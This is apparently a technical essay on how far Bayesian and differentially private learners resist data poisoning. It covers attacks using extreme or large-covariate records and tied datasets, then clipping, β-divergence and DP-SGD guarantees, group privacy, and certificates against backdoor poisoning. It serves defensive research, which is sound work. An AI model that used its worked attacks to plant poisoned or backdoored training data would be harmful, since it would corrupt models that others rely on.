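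If the prior has heavier tails than g, one chosen record can dominate the posterior. An example uses the same t-distribution for g, a standard Cauchy prior, p = 0.1 and 99 random records centred on 0. If θ is very far from 0, all 99 records must count as replacements. Each is then about ten times less likely, so together they favour the neighbourhood of 0 by about 10¹⁰⁰ to 1. Without the plain Gaussian to penalise distance, these odds do not grow as θ moves further away. The attacker's record z favours θ near z, and its advantage grows like z⁴, because g falls like 1/z⁶ and the prior only like 1/z². The two effects balance when z is about 10²⁵. At 10²⁶, the neighbourhood of z typically holds more than 99% of the posterior mass.

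A random record this large has a probability below 1 in 10¹²⁰, so it hardly affects a guarantee for random data. The extension to polynomial-tailed priors that Hu and colleagues expect may well hold for random records, but it would not protect against one chosen by an attacker. The attack needs an extremely large value, whose number of digits grows in proportion to the number of genuine records. Even so, the largest standard 64-bit floating-point value, about 10³⁰⁸, would outweigh about 1,200 genuine records. A Gaussian prior or a simple range check prevents the attack.

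### The analyst must enforce the limit on covariates

For regression, Theorem 4 requires a limit, such as 1, on the size of each covariate (explanatory variable). For random data, this is an assumption about the population. An attacker can submit a record that exceeds the limit unless the analyst checks every submitted record.

Suppose 10,000 records have a single covariate equal to 1 or −1, the true coefficient is 0, the noise has variance 1, and the analyst uses a Cauchy g with p = 0.1. The posterior standard deviation of θ is about 0.011. An attacker submits a record with a covariate of 1,000 and an outcome of 20, which fits θ = 0.02 perfectly. The record has a density of 0.36 under θ = 0.02. Its density is about 4,500 times lower under θ = 0, at 0.00008, and there it is almost certainly a replacement. Adding the record raises the probability that a posterior sample falls between 0.017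 and 0.023 from about 4% to about 99%.

The heavy tail of g does not help here because the outcome isn't far out in the tail. The large covariate turns a tiny change in θ into a large change in the predicted outcome, so an ordinary outcome can single out a narrow range of coefficients. The attacker can move the posterior further by using larger covariates.

The analyst can reject such records or clip their covariates, but should fix the limit in advance. Dividing all covariates by the largest one observed would satisfy the formal condition but would not protect against the attacker. The attacker's covariate would become 1 and the genuine ones would shrink to 0.001, so 10,000 genuine records would contain very little information about the rescaled coefficient.

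### Deleting or duplicating a genuine record

An attacker who can read the data may prefer to delete a genuine record. The remaining n − 1 records are then no longer a random sample, because the attacker looked at all n before choosing which to remove. The bound has to hold for all n possible deletions at once.

One way to achieve this is to add up the failure probabilities, which multiplies the total by n. In the earlier example with a Hellinger radius of 0.1 and 4.6 billion records, offsetting that factor of n requires nφ_n² to rise by about 18,000 if c₅ has its largest possible value, which is again small compared with 46 million.

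Bounding the effect of a deletion directly avoids the multiplication. Deleting a record x divides the posterior mass at θ by d(x; θ), which is at least p g(x)/k_p(x; θ*). In the Gaussian–Cauchy example with a true mean of 0, deletion therefore multiplies the mass outside A_n by at most 14.7, whichever record the attacker picks.

An attacker who duplicates a record is inserting a chosen value that already occurs in the data, so a bound that covers every z also covers all n possible duplicates. If the copy overwrites another genuine record, the attacker has made both a deletion and an insertion, so both factors apply.

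An attacker often adds a record, for example by planting a web page. Hu and colleagues prove a version of Theorem 4 for datasets that differ by one added or removed record. Its ε is about half that of Theorem 4, because the two posteriors differ by one likelihood factor instead of two. This version also assumes random records, but the same argument extends it to a record chosen by the attacker.

### Random replacement leaves most poisoned records in place

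The replacement step may delete the attacker's record before the analysis begins, but this accounts for little of the protection. When p = 0.1, the record survives 90% of the time, so replacement reduces the attacker's average effect on the probability of any outcome by only 10%. As the dataset grows and p falls, replacement removes the record even less often.

Nearly all the protection against an attacker's record comes from the contaminated likelihood. If an analyst replaced records at random and then fitted the plain Gaussian likelihood, a record with the value 1,010 in a dataset of 100 records would still move the posterior mean by about 10 in nine cases out of ten, and the Cauchy replacements would add more outliers. If the analyst instead skipped the replacement and fitted the contaminated likelihood to the original data, the same record would barely move the posterior mean. However,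 Theorem 4 would not apply, because the genuine records would follow f instead of k_p.

### The other records must concentrate the posterior

The argument for one chosen record requires a small o(D), meaning that the other records must already place nearly all the posterior mass in one small region. This is very likely when the records are drawn at random from the fitted model. Without this assumption, one record can decide where most of the posterior mass goes, even under the contaminated likelihood.

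Suppose the model is still Gaussian with a standard Cauchy g, p = 0.1 and a standard Gaussian prior, but half of the 100 shared records equal −5 and half equal 5. The posterior has two equal peaks, near −5 and 5, and at each peak the model treats the other half of the data as replacements. Changing one additional record from −5 to 5 raises the probability that a posterior sample is positive from about 0.3% to about 99.7%. The cap on the record's pull holds at every θ, but it does not prevent a change this large when the posterior is split between two distant regions.

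Such a tie can occur without an attacker. If each of 10,000 shared records is equally likely to be −5 or 5, the probability that the two groups are exactly equal is about 0.8%. This probability falls in proportion to 1/√n, whereas Theorem 4's failure probability falls exponentially. The theorem's probability does not apply here because the model is wrong for these data. An attacker who controls several records could also try to create a tie.

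The proof uses the randomness of the shared dataset D only to show that the posterior lies almost entirely in one small region. It would therefore work for any shared dataset with that property, which an analyst could check directly by refitting the model with each record left out in turn.

Logistic regression with fair-coin replacement keeps some protection even if the attacker controls the whole dataset. With p = 0.1, exchanging one record changes the likelihood by a factor of at most 19 and the normalising constant by at most another 19. The posterior density therefore changes by a factor of at most 361, which gives ε ≤ 5.9 with δ = 0 for every pair of neighbouring datasets. This guarantee is weak, since it allows an outcome's probability to rise from 0.1% to 36%, and it does not improve as the dataset grows.

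## Proofs that cover every possible dataset: bounded losses, clipping and noise

Several other mechanisms have guarantees that cover every pair of neighbouring datasets, including pairs an attacker chose, as the bound of 5.9 for logistic regression does. Some limit how much one record's likelihood can vary, and others add noise while the model is learning. All these mechanisms reduce accuracy, and the guarantees for exact posterior samples do not improve as the dataset grows.

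### A limit on the log-likelihood

Let X and Z be neighbouring datasets, with the record x in X where Z has z, and write

c(θ) = log f(x; θ) − log f(z; θ)

Suppose c(θ) lies between a and b for every θ. Exchanging z for x multiplies the numerator in Bayes' rule by e^c(θ), which is at most e^b. The normalising constant is the integral of that numerator, so the exchange multiplies it by at least e^a. The posterior density therefore rises by a factor of at most e^b/e^a at any θ, which gives

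ε = b − a, with δ = 0

*Privacy for Free* (Wang, Fienberg and Smola, 2015) proved a version of this result for log-likelihoods between −B and B. In that case c(θ) lies between −2B and 2B, so ε = 4B. *On Inherent Privacy of Posterior Sampling* (Zhou and Liu, 2026) shows that ε depends only on the width b − a, which can be much smaller than 4B. In the logistic example with p = 0.1, every log-likelihood lies between −3.00 and −0.05. With B = 3, the formula 4B gives ε = 12, while the width of c(θ) gives ε = 5.9.

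Many ordinary models have no such limit, because their log-likelihood goes to minus infinity when a record becomes impossible. A small change to the prior sometimes helps. In the coin-tossing model with six possible values of θ, Dimitrakakis and colleagues' condition fails because θ can be 0 or 1. If the prior excludes both values, θ runs from 0.2 to 0.8, c(θ) lies between −1.39 and 1.39, and ε is 2.8.

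For continuous data, the analyst can restrict both the records and the parameter. Wang and colleagues show that if every record has size at most R, and the log-likelihood changes by at most L per unit change in the record, then ε = 4LR. For a Gaussian mean with variance 1, where the records and the mean all lie between −1 and 1, L is 2 and the formula gives ε = 8, although the width of c(θ) is only 4.

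Dimitrakakis and colleagues also allow a guarantee that weakens as the distance between x and z grows. This suits some privacy problems, such as hiding a person's exact location within a city, but it gives little protection against poisoning. For example, if the Gaussian mean stays between −1 and 1 but the records are unbounded, changing a record from 0 to 1,010 gives an ε of 2,020.

The value b − a does not depend on the dataset size n. In the coin-tossing model with fair-coin replacement, suppose nearly all records are 0, so the posterior is concentrated near θ = 0. Changing one more record from 0 to 1 multiplies the ratio of the density at θ = 1 to the density at θ = 0 by 361, whether the dataset has a hundred records or a billion. The posterior probability near θ = 1 becomes negligible as the dataset grows, but a guarantee with δ = 0 must hold even for events of negligible probability.

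An analyst who needs a smaller ε can multiply the log-likelihood by a weight w below 1. Wang and colleagues set w = ε/4B and work out the cost for large datasets. The best ordinary estimate has variance 1/(nI), where I is the Fisher information per record. Weighting leaves the centre of the posterior where it was but widens the posterior, so drawing a sample adds a further variance of 1/(wnI). The total is

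(1 + 4B/ε) / (nI)

An unweighted posterior sample has twice the variance of the best estimate. With the weighting for B = 3 and ε = 1, the sample has 13 times the variance of the best estimate. Using the width of 5.9 in place of 4B reduces the factor to 6.9.

For many posterior samples, the analyst can do better than adding up the values of ε. Zhou and Liu derive an exact formula for the Rényi divergence between neighbouring posteriors. This quantity averages powers of the density ratio, and its order α sets how heavily the largest ratios count:

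D_α = log E[e^(−c(θ))] + log E[e^((α−1)c(θ))] / (α − 1)

Here E is the average over the posterior given X. The divergences of separate samples add, and a standard formula converts the total into ε and δ. If 100 samples each have b − a = 0.1, adding these values gives ε = 10. Zhou and Liu's bound on the divergence gives ε of about 2.5, with δ = 0.00001, because the density ratio is usually well below its maximum.

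### Minami's result: a limit on the slope

A record's pull on θ is the slope of its log-likelihood, which can be bounded even when the log-likelihood itself is not, as with Huber's loss. Minami, Arai and colleagues (2016) prove a privacy guarantee for such losses in *Differential Privacy without Sensitivity*.

They require the loss to be convex, meaning that its slope never decreases as θ increases, and the prior to be at least as concentrated as a Gaussian with variance 1/m. As Jewson, Ghalebikesabi and Holmes (2023) state the result in *Differentially Private Statistical Inference through β-Divergence One Posterior Sampling*, a posterior sample satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if no record's pull exceeds L and the analyst gives the log-likelihood the weight

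w = (ε/2L) · √(m / (1 + 2 log(1/δ)))

Geumlek, Song and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy Mechanisms for Posterior Sampling*, prove a similar bound, and their proof explains the formula. Convex losses can only make the posterior more concentrated than the prior. Replacing one record changes the slope of the weighted log-likelihood by at most 2wL. The log ratio of the two posterior densities therefore fluctuates no more than a Gaussian variable with standard deviation 2wL/√m. For δ = 0.00001, Minami and colleagues' ε is about 4.9 times this standard deviation.

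Convexity matters because it prevents the posterior from splitting between distant peaks. In the earlier tied dataset, with half the records at −5 and half at 5, one additional record determined the sign of nearly every posterior sample under the contaminated likelihood. Under Huber's loss with threshold 1 and the same standard Gaussian prior, the two groups' effects cancel in the region between them, and the posterior has a single peak near 0. Moving the additional record from −5 to 5 still raises the probability of a positive sample from 16% to 84%, and the guaranteed ε at full weight is 9.8. If the analyst reduces the weight to 0.10 to obtain ε = 1, the probability rises only from 46% to 54%.

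With that weight, the estimate's variance is about 11 times that of the best estimate, by the calculation that Wang and colleagues use. A more concentrated prior permits a larger weight, but pulls the estimate towards the prior's centre. The bound can rely only on the prior's concentration, because some datasets, like the tied one, add almost none. As with a bounded log-likelihood, ε therefore does not fall as n grows.

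The conditions hold for logistic regression with bounded covariates. They exclude the ordinary Gaussian likelihood, because a single record's pull is unlimited. They also exclude the contaminated likelihood, because the pull of distant records falls back towards zero, which makes the loss non-convex.

### β-divergence: bounding the density instead of its logarithm

Jewson and colleagues replace the log-likelihood in Bayes' rule with a different function of the same density. For a constant β above 1, the loss of a record x is

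ℓ(x; θ) = −f(x; θ)^(β−1)/(β − 1) + (1/β) ∫ f(u; θ)^β du

The posterior is proportional to the prior times the product of exp(−ℓ) over all records. As β approaches 1, the loss approaches the negative log-likelihood up to a constant, so the posterior approaches the ordinary one.

Bounding a density f is much easier than bounding its logarithm. A density is never negative, so it needs only an upper limit M, whereas its logarithm also needs a lower one. When f is close to zero, −log f is very large, but f^(β−1)/(β − 1) is close to zero. For discrete data, such as yes-or-no outcomes, M is 1. For a Gaussian with standard deviation at least s, M is 1/(s√(2π)), or about 0.4/s. If there is no natural value for s, Jewson and colleagues propose adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every outcome, which leaves the mean unchanged.

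Their sensitivity lemma limits the effect of exchanging two records. The integral does not depend on the record, so it cancels:

|ℓ(x; θ) − ℓ(z; θ)| = |f(x; θ)^(β−1) − f(z; θ)^(β−1)| / (β − 1) ≤ M^(β−1)/(β − 1)

The normalising constant can change by the same factor, which doubles the bound:

ε = 2M^(β−1)/(β − 1), with δ = 0

This holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets. In regression the integral can depend on a record's covariates, so the cancellation in the proof is not automatic. The bound still holds for logistic regression and for Gaussian regression with constant variance, but a model whose variance depends on the covariates needs a separate check. Where the bound holds, it requires no limit on covariates, unlike Theorem 4. A record with a covariate of 1,000 may favour only a narrow range of coefficients, but by no more than M^(β−1)/(β − 1).

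For logistic regression with the β-loss, ε is 2/(β − 1), so β = 1.33 gives ε = 6. In one of Jewson and colleagues' examples, Minami and colleagues' weighted likelihood reaches the same ε with a weight of 0.09. When both outcomes are about equally likely, the large-sample variance at this ε is 2.3 times the best estimate's for the β-loss and about 12 times for the weighted likelihood. Setting β = 3 lowers ε to 1 but raises the β-loss variance to 5 times the best estimate's. For a Gaussian mean with known variance 1, the best estimate has variance 1/n. The β-loss gives ε = 2.5 and a variance of 4.1/n at β = 1.5, and ε = 0.8 and a variance of 8.6/n at β = 2.

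For continuous data, ε depends on the units of measurement. Recording heights in centimetres instead of metres divides the density by 100, which reduces ε for any given β. It also shrinks the loss of every record by the same factor, so the data count for less against the prior, just as they would if the loss were given a smaller weight.

For every β above 1, the β-posterior concentrates on the true parameter if the model is right, but on a different parameter from the ordinary posterior if the model is wrong. Suppose 90% of records come from N(0, 1) and 10% from N(10, 1), and the analyst fits a single Gaussian with variance 1. The ordinary posterior concentrates at the overall mean of 1, while the β-posterior with β = 1.5 concentrates almost exactly at 0. This helps if the distant records are errors or poison, but it is a serious fault if they are a genuine minority that the analyst wanted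 to count.

Jewson and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and standard public datasets. In logistic regression, it estimated the coefficients more accurately than both Minami and colleagues' method and an older method that adds noise to the finished estimate. The advantage grew with the number of records and with ε. For neural networks with ten hidden units, the β-posterior predicted better than training with clipped and noisy gradients on larger datasets, but worse on small ones. These networks are very small. The samples also came from an approximate sampler, so the stated ε was not strictly guaranteed.

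### Two influence curves that return to zero

For a Gaussian mean with variance 1, a record's pull under the β-loss is (x − θ) f(x; θ)^(β−1). The pull grows with the record's distance from θ, peaks at 1/√(β − 1) standard deviations and then falls towards zero. Jewson and colleagues found the same shape when they measured how far one additional observation moves a posterior based on 1,000 others. The next table compares the pull at θ = 0 with that of the contaminated likelihood with a standard Cauchy g and p = 0.1. Setting β = 1.16 puts the peak at 2.5, as in the contaminated likelihood.

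| Record x | Contaminated likelihood | β = 1.16 (ε = 10.8) | β = 1.5 (ε = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 1.26 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.58 | 0.006 |

The contaminated likelihood follows the plain Gaussian more closely for ordinary records and drops more abruptly. It looks like the better compromise on these figures, but only the β-loss has a guarantee that holds for every dataset.

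The reason is that a record also affects the posterior at parameter values close to itself, far from θ = 0, and its total effect is the sum of its effects at all parameter values. Under the contaminated likelihood, a distant enough record can multiply the posterior mass near itself by any factor. With β = 1.5, no record can multiply the mass anywhere by more than 3.5, relative to values of θ that fit the record badly. In the tied dataset, moving one record from −5 to 5 raises the probability of a positive sample from about 22% to 78% with β = 1.5, compared with 0.3% to 99.7% under the contaminated likelihood.

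### Clipped gradients and added noise

Most large models learn by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly draws a random batch of records, averages the gradients of their losses and moves the parameters a small step to reduce the loss. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016, changes what happens inside each step:

1. Draw a random batch of records and compute each record's gradient separately.
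2. Shorten any gradient longer than a fixed length C to exactly C, keeping its direction.
3. Add up the shortened gradients.
4. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation proportional to C.
5. Divide by the batch size and take the step.

Suppose a model has one parameter, the clipping threshold C is 1, and four records in a batch have gradients of 0.3, −0.5, 0.8 and 1,000, the last from an attacker. The gradients sum to 1,000.6. Clipping reduces the attacker's gradient to 1 and the sum to 1.6. Replacing one record with any other can change the clipped sum by at most 2, because each clipped gradient lies between −1 and 1.

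The noise must hide a change of 2. According to a standard result that Wang and colleagues use, a step satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, for ε below 1, if the noise has a standard deviation of at least

2C · √(2 log(1.25/δ)) / ε

For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁹, the noise is about 26. In a batch of four, it would be much larger than the sum of 1.6, but in a batch of 1,000 it adds only 0.026 to the average gradient, which is close to the variation from drawing the batch at random.

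If the 1,000 records come from a dataset of 100,000, each record has a 1% chance of being in a given batch. Wang and colleagues cite a lemma showing that this reduces the ε of each step from 0.5 to 2 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.01. Adding this up over 1,000 steps gives ε = 10. The advanced composition theorem, which takes into account that large privacy losses rarely coincide, gives about 1.6, with a total δ of 0.000011. Later accounting methods give a smaller ε for the same noise.

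This argument makes no assumptions about the loss, the prior or the records, because the analyst enforces the limit by clipping. It also covers every intermediate parameter value, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker watches the whole training run. The guarantee applies to whatever unit the analyst clips. If a language model's developer clips the gradient of each token sequence, the guarantee covers a change to one sequence, but it does not hold at the same ε for a user who wrote hundreds of sequences.

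Clipping can bias the estimate, separately from the error caused by added noise. For a Gaussian mean θ, the gradient for a record x is θ − x, and clipping it at C gives the gradient of Huber's loss with threshold C. If 90% of records are 0 and 10% are 10, the mean is 1, but with C = 1 the clipped gradients sum to zero at θ ≈ 0.11. More data would not correct this bias, even without added noise. A larger C reduces the bias but requires proportionally more noise.

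With clipping, a record at 1,010 still has the maximum influence of 1, whereas it has almost no influence under the contaminated likelihood or the β-loss. An attacker facing DP-SGD can therefore choose an extreme record without reducing its influence. Jewson and colleagues suggest replacing clipping in DP-SGD with the β-loss. This would require bounding the gradient of the β-loss, which for logistic regression again means limiting the covariates.

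### What an approximate sampler loses

Like Theorem 4, the guarantees for posterior samples assume an exact draw, which a Markov chain only approximates. Bertazzi, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Differential privacy guarantees of Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms*, measure the remaining error by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If an exact posterior sample satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy and the chain's output is within distance t of the posterior for every dataset, then the output satisfies the inequality with the same ε and

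δ′ = δ + (1 + e^ε) t

The added term stays below 0.00001 only if t is below 2.7 millionths when ε = 1, or below 25 billionths when ε = 6, so the weaker guarantee needs a more accurate sampler.

A guarantee for every dataset must hold even when an attacker supplies some of the data. A Markov chain may converge quickly on ordinary records and very slowly on records that split the posterior between two peaks. Jewson and colleagues relied on their software's convergence warnings, which can reveal problems on the dataset being used but cannot establish convergence for all neighbouring datasets.

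A private sampler cannot rescue a posterior that is not private itself. Bertazzi and colleagues prove that if the chain's output satisfies (ε, δ₁)-differential privacy and the posterior violates it for some larger δ₂, then for at least one dataset the two are further apart than

(δ₂ − δ₁) / (1 + e^ε)

The plain Gaussian posterior violates the inequality for every δ below 1. Any sampler that satisfies the inequality with ε = 1 and a negligible δ must therefore differ from this posterior by almost 0.27 in total variation distance on some dataset.

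Bertazzi and colleagues also analyse Langevin samplers, which follow the gradient of the log posterior and add Gaussian noise at every step. One theorem gives a guarantee for the final draw, with an ε that does not grow with the number of steps. However, it assumes a limit c on the combined contribution of all the records to the gradient, rather than on each record's contribution. With a standard Gaussian prior and very small steps, achieving ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 requires c to be about 0.06. The whole dataset could then move the posterior mean by at most 0.06 prior standard deviations, which rules out learning much from the data.

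Their theorem for the entire path of a noisy gradient sampler is more useful, because it requires a limit only on the difference between two records' gradients. With Huber's loss at threshold 1, two gradients differ by at most 2. If the sampler uses all 10,000 records at every step, with the amount of noise that makes the posterior its target, then after 200 steps of size 0.1 the theorem gives ε ≈ 0.31 with δ = 0.00001 for every pair of neighbouring datasets. With a million records and the same number of steps, ε is about 0.03.

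This guarantee improves as the dataset grows, unlike the bounds for exact posterior samples. When the records look like Gaussian draws, 200 steps also bring the chain close to the posterior. If one record could move the exact posterior far, however, the chain must remain some distance from that posterior.

The same theorem suggests a way to get a privacy guarantee for the contaminated likelihood that holds for every dataset, though this is an inference and not a published result. In the Gaussian–Cauchy example with p = 0.1, an analyst could clip every record's pull at 2, just above its peak at θ = 0, and run the noisy sampler for the same 200 steps. With 10,000 records, ε would be about 0.64 whatever the records were. The protection would come from the clipping and the noise, and the heavy tail of g would further reduce the influence of distant records.

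### The mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | Datasets that the guarantee covers | What must be bounded | Does the target posterior change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate contamination (Hu and colleagues) | Random draws from the fitted model, with high probability | The gradient of f relative to g, and covariates in regression | Yes, to the posterior of the contaminated model |
| Bounded log-likelihood (Wang and colleagues; Zhou and Liu) | All that obey the limits on records | The variation of a record's log-likelihood over all θ | Only if the analyst lowers the weight to reduce ε |
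| Convex loss with bounded slope (Minami and colleagues) | All that obey the limits on covariates | Each record's pull; the prior must also be concentrated | Yes, it becomes wider when the weight is below 1 |
| β-divergence posterior (Jewson and colleagues) | All | The density f | Yes, and it settles on a different parameter if the model is wrong |
| DP-SGD | All | Nothing in advance, because clipping limits each gradient | It has no target posterior, but clipping can move the solution |
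| Noisy gradient sampler, whole path (Bertazzi and colleagues) | All that obey the limit on gradients | The difference between two records' gradients | No, but the output may be far from the posterior on some datasets |

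## Proofs about many poisoned records

The guarantees so far concern one changed record, but an attacker who can plant one web page can usually plant several. A one-record guarantee implies a weaker one for k records, but for the contaminated posterior this weaker guarantee is useful for only about six records in a million. Newer certificates are proofs that no attack within a stated limit can change a given prediction. They are based on an analysis of all k changes together and can cover tens or hundreds of records, but most apply to a vote over many trained models instead of a single released model.

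### Group privacy

An attacker who changes k records could have changed them one at a time. This gives a chain of datasets D₀, D₁, …, D_k, in which each dataset is a neighbour of the next. Let P_j be the probability that a learner trained on D_j produces an outcome in some set S. If the learner satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, then P₀ ≤ e^ε P₁ + δ and P₁ ≤ e^ε P₂ + δ. Substituting the second inequality into the first gives

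P₀ ≤ e^(2ε) P₂ + δ(1 + e^ε)

After k steps, the terms multiplying δ form a geometric series, and the result is group privacy:

P₀ ≤ e^(kε) P_k + δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

The exponent grows in proportion to k, so the factor grows exponentially. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, ten changed records give a factor of 2.7 and an additive term of 0.00016. At 93 records, the additive term alone exceeds 1, so the inequality no longer limits anything.

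The count k refers to whatever unit the guarantee protects, so a user who wrote 300 token sequences can count as 300 changes.

### How far k records can lower an attacker's cost

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used group privacy to bound what an attacker can achieve. Their attacker knows the whole training set and the learning algorithm, including the distribution of its noise, but not the specific noise the learner will draw. The attacker may alter, add or delete up to k records.

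A cost function C(θ) describes the attacker's goal, with lower values being better for the attacker. To push the model towards a target θ′, for example, the attacker can use half the squared distance between θ and θ′. To cause mistakes on certain inputs, the attacker can use minus the model's loss on them. J(D) is the average of C over the models that the learner might produce from the dataset D. For δ = 0, Ma and colleagues prove that every poisoned dataset D′ within k changes of D satisfies

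J(D′) ≥ e^(−kε) J(D) if C is never negative

J(D′) ≥ e^(kε) J(D) if C is never positive

The average of a non-negative cost equals the integral, over all thresholds a, of the probability that the cost exceeds a. Differential privacy limits this probability at every threshold, so it also limits the integral. The first inequality means that the attacker can never bring a positive average cost to zero. To divide it by τ, the attacker must change at least

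k = (log τ)/ε

records, rounded up. For a tenfold reduction that means 24 records if ε = 0.1, three if ε = 1 and one if ε = 5. These numbers are necessary for the attack, but they may not be sufficient.

When δ is positive, the cost must also have a limit, because an event with probability δ could otherwise carry an enormous cost. If |C| is at most B and a = Bδ/(e^ε − 1), the bound for non-negative costs becomes

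J(D′) ≥ e^(−kε)(J(D) + a) − a

The right-hand side reaches zero at a finite k, and from that point on the theorem no longer rules out a perfect attack. For non-positive costs, the corresponding bound is e^(kε)(J(D) − a) + a.

Suppose a learner with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001 has an average error rate of 5% on clean data. An analyst can apply the theorem to both the error rate and the accuracy and keep the stricter limit.

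| Records changed | Highest average error rate the theorem allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 13.6% |
| 20 | 37% |
| 30 | 95% |
| 93 | 100% |

The size of the dataset does not appear in these formulas, so it matters only if a larger dataset gives the learner a smaller ε. If an attacker controls 1% of 100,000 records, keeping kε at 1 requires ε = 0.001. Most of the guarantees for exact posterior samples have a much larger ε, such as 5.9 for logistic regression with fair-coin replacement.

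### About six records in a million for the contaminated posterior

Under Hu and colleagues' rates for regression, ε_n is of order n^(−1/(2q)) for some q above 4. So kε_n stays bounded only if k grows no faster than n^(1/(2q)), which is slower than n^(1/8). Ignoring constants, n^(1/8) is about 6 for a million records and 13 for a billion.

Strictly, Theorem 4 does not support even this calculation. Each step of the group-privacy chain needs the inequality to hold for the dataset reached so far, and after the first step that dataset contains a record the attacker chose. The argument for one chosen record extends to this case, again as an inference from the published proof. Let D now be the n − k records that the attacker leaves alone, all of them random. Exchanging the other k records changes the likelihood inside A_n by at most a factor η^k, and the same reasoning as before gives

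P(S | X) ≤ η^k (η^k + δ′) · P(S | Z) + δ′, where δ′ = M^k · η^(k/2) · o(D)

As before, o(D) is the posterior odds, given D, that θ lies outside A_n, and M bounds the factor by which one record can multiply the mass outside A_n. If δ′ is small, ε is about 2k log η, which is k times the value for one record.

The additive term δ′ grows exponentially with k, but o(D) starts extremely small. In the logistic example, each chosen record multiplies the outside mass by at most 19, and nφ_n² must rise by 71 to offset this. The term therefore stays small until k is of order nφ_n², which in Hu and colleagues' models grows faster than √n. The factor e^(kε) becomes useless at much smaller k.

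The theorem's guarantee stops at six records, but this does not show that an attack with seven would succeed. In the Gaussian–Cauchy example with p = 0.1, a record moves the posterior most when its value is about 2.5. Replacing six typical records out of a million with that value moves the posterior by about 0.013 of its standard deviation, which changes the probability of any outcome by at most about half a percentage point. Moving the posterior by one standard deviation, which is only 0.0011, takes about 450 such records.

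But an attacker who chooses enough of the records can move the concentration region A_n itself. With 10,000 records, the region in the earlier example extends 0.045 to each side of the true mean. If the attacker sets 200 of those records to 2.5, the centre of the posterior moves to about 0.05, and roughly two-thirds of the posterior mass falls outside the original region. Under the model, values like 2.5 are mostly genuine, so the heavy tail of g does little to limit the shift. The error is still small in absolute terms, but a proof that assumes the posterior stays inside A_n no longer applies.

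### Using the whole privacy profile

Group privacy is weak partly because it describes a learner by a single pair of ε and δ. Suppose an algorithm adds Gaussian noise to a sum, and one changed record can shift the sum by 0.1 standard deviations of the noise. With δ = 0.00001, ε is about 0.34. For ten changed records, group privacy then allows the probability of an outcome to rise from 10% to 97%.

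The same algorithm satisfies the definition with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0088. Group privacy with this pair limits the rise to 41%. The exact limit is 39%, because ten records can shift the sum by at most one standard deviation. The analyst can find a good bound only by considering the whole privacy profile, the function δ(ε) that gives the smallest valid δ for each ε.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses these profiles to certify predictions against backdoor attacks, in which someone poisons the training data and later alters the input to be classified, for instance by adding a small trigger pattern to an image. The "primal" description of privacy measures how reliably a statistical test could tell from the output whether the data were clean or poisoned. The "dual" description is the privacy profile. The two contain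 the same information, but profiles make it much easier for a computer to combine different training and inference steps.

The certificate concerns a vote. The analyst trains many models with fresh randomness, and the most frequent prediction wins. Let p₁ be a lower limit on the winner's share and p₂ an upper limit on the runner-up's. If the profile for the attacker's budget is δ(ε), the prediction cannot change as long as

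max over ε of e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1

The first term is the smallest share the attacker can leave the winner. The second is the smallest combined share the attacker can leave all classes except the runner-up, so subtracting it from 1 gives the largest share the runner-up can reach.

The simplest example is Deep Partition Aggregation, which splits the dataset into N parts and trains one model on each. An added or deleted record affects only one part, so R such records can change at most R of the N votes. The condition reduces to p₁ − p₂ > 2R/N. If 70 of 100 models vote for the winner and 20 for the runner-up, the certificate covers up to 24 added or deleted records, because an attacker could force a tie with 25.

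The analyst adds Gaussian noise to each test input to cover the trigger as well. Suppose there are two classes, the winner has 90% of the vote, the attacker controls ten of the 100 parts, and the trigger's size is half the noise's standard deviation. The winner then keeps at least 69% of the vote, compared with 80% if the attacker could not alter the test input.

For DP-SGD, the method uses the fact that the attacker's records rarely fall into the same batch. The number in each batch follows a binomial distribution, and each record shifts the sum of clipped gradients by at most the clipping length. The analyst must check every mix of additions and deletions separately, so a budget of R requires R + 1 cases.

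The experiments fine-tuned an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They used batches of 128, noise of three times the clipping length and eight passes through the data. With these settings, the random batches and noise behave almost like Gaussian noise with a larger standard deviation. By that approximation, a CIFAR-10 prediction with 99% of the vote withstands about 48 added or deleted images, or 0.1% of the dataset, and one with 90% withstands about 26. The guarantee does not cover poisoning of the ImageNet images used to pre-train the classifier.

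The new accounting certified higher accuracy than an earlier certificate for DP-SGD by Liu and colleagues (2023). The same work found a mistake in the earlier analysis, which did not account for how the shift in the gradient sum grows with the number of changed records. An error like this makes a certificate unreliable, and ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal it.

Certificates like these start from the data the analyst has, which may already contain poison. They are still useful because, if every dataset within R changes of the analyst's data gives the same prediction, so does the unknown clean dataset, provided it is within R changes.

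### Limiting the size of each change

Many attackers make only small changes to each poisoned record so that it looks normal. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, prove certificates for this case. The attacker's budget sets separate limits on the number of altered training records and on the size of the change to each record's features, to its label, and to the test input. The attacker can replace records but cannot add or delete them.

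The analyst trains each model on a random subset, or bag, of the data and may also add noise to the features, labels and test input. To measure how much the attacker can change the result, Rose and Oprea use f-divergences, a family of distances between probability distributions that includes total variation distance. They group the bags by the number of poisoned records, s, bound the divergence for each group and average the bounds. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and feature changes of size at most c, the bound on total variation distance is

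τ = Σ P(s) · (2Φ(c√s/2σ) − 1)

Here P(s) is the probability that a bag contains s poisoned records, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the winner leads the runner-up by more than 2τ, the prediction is safe.

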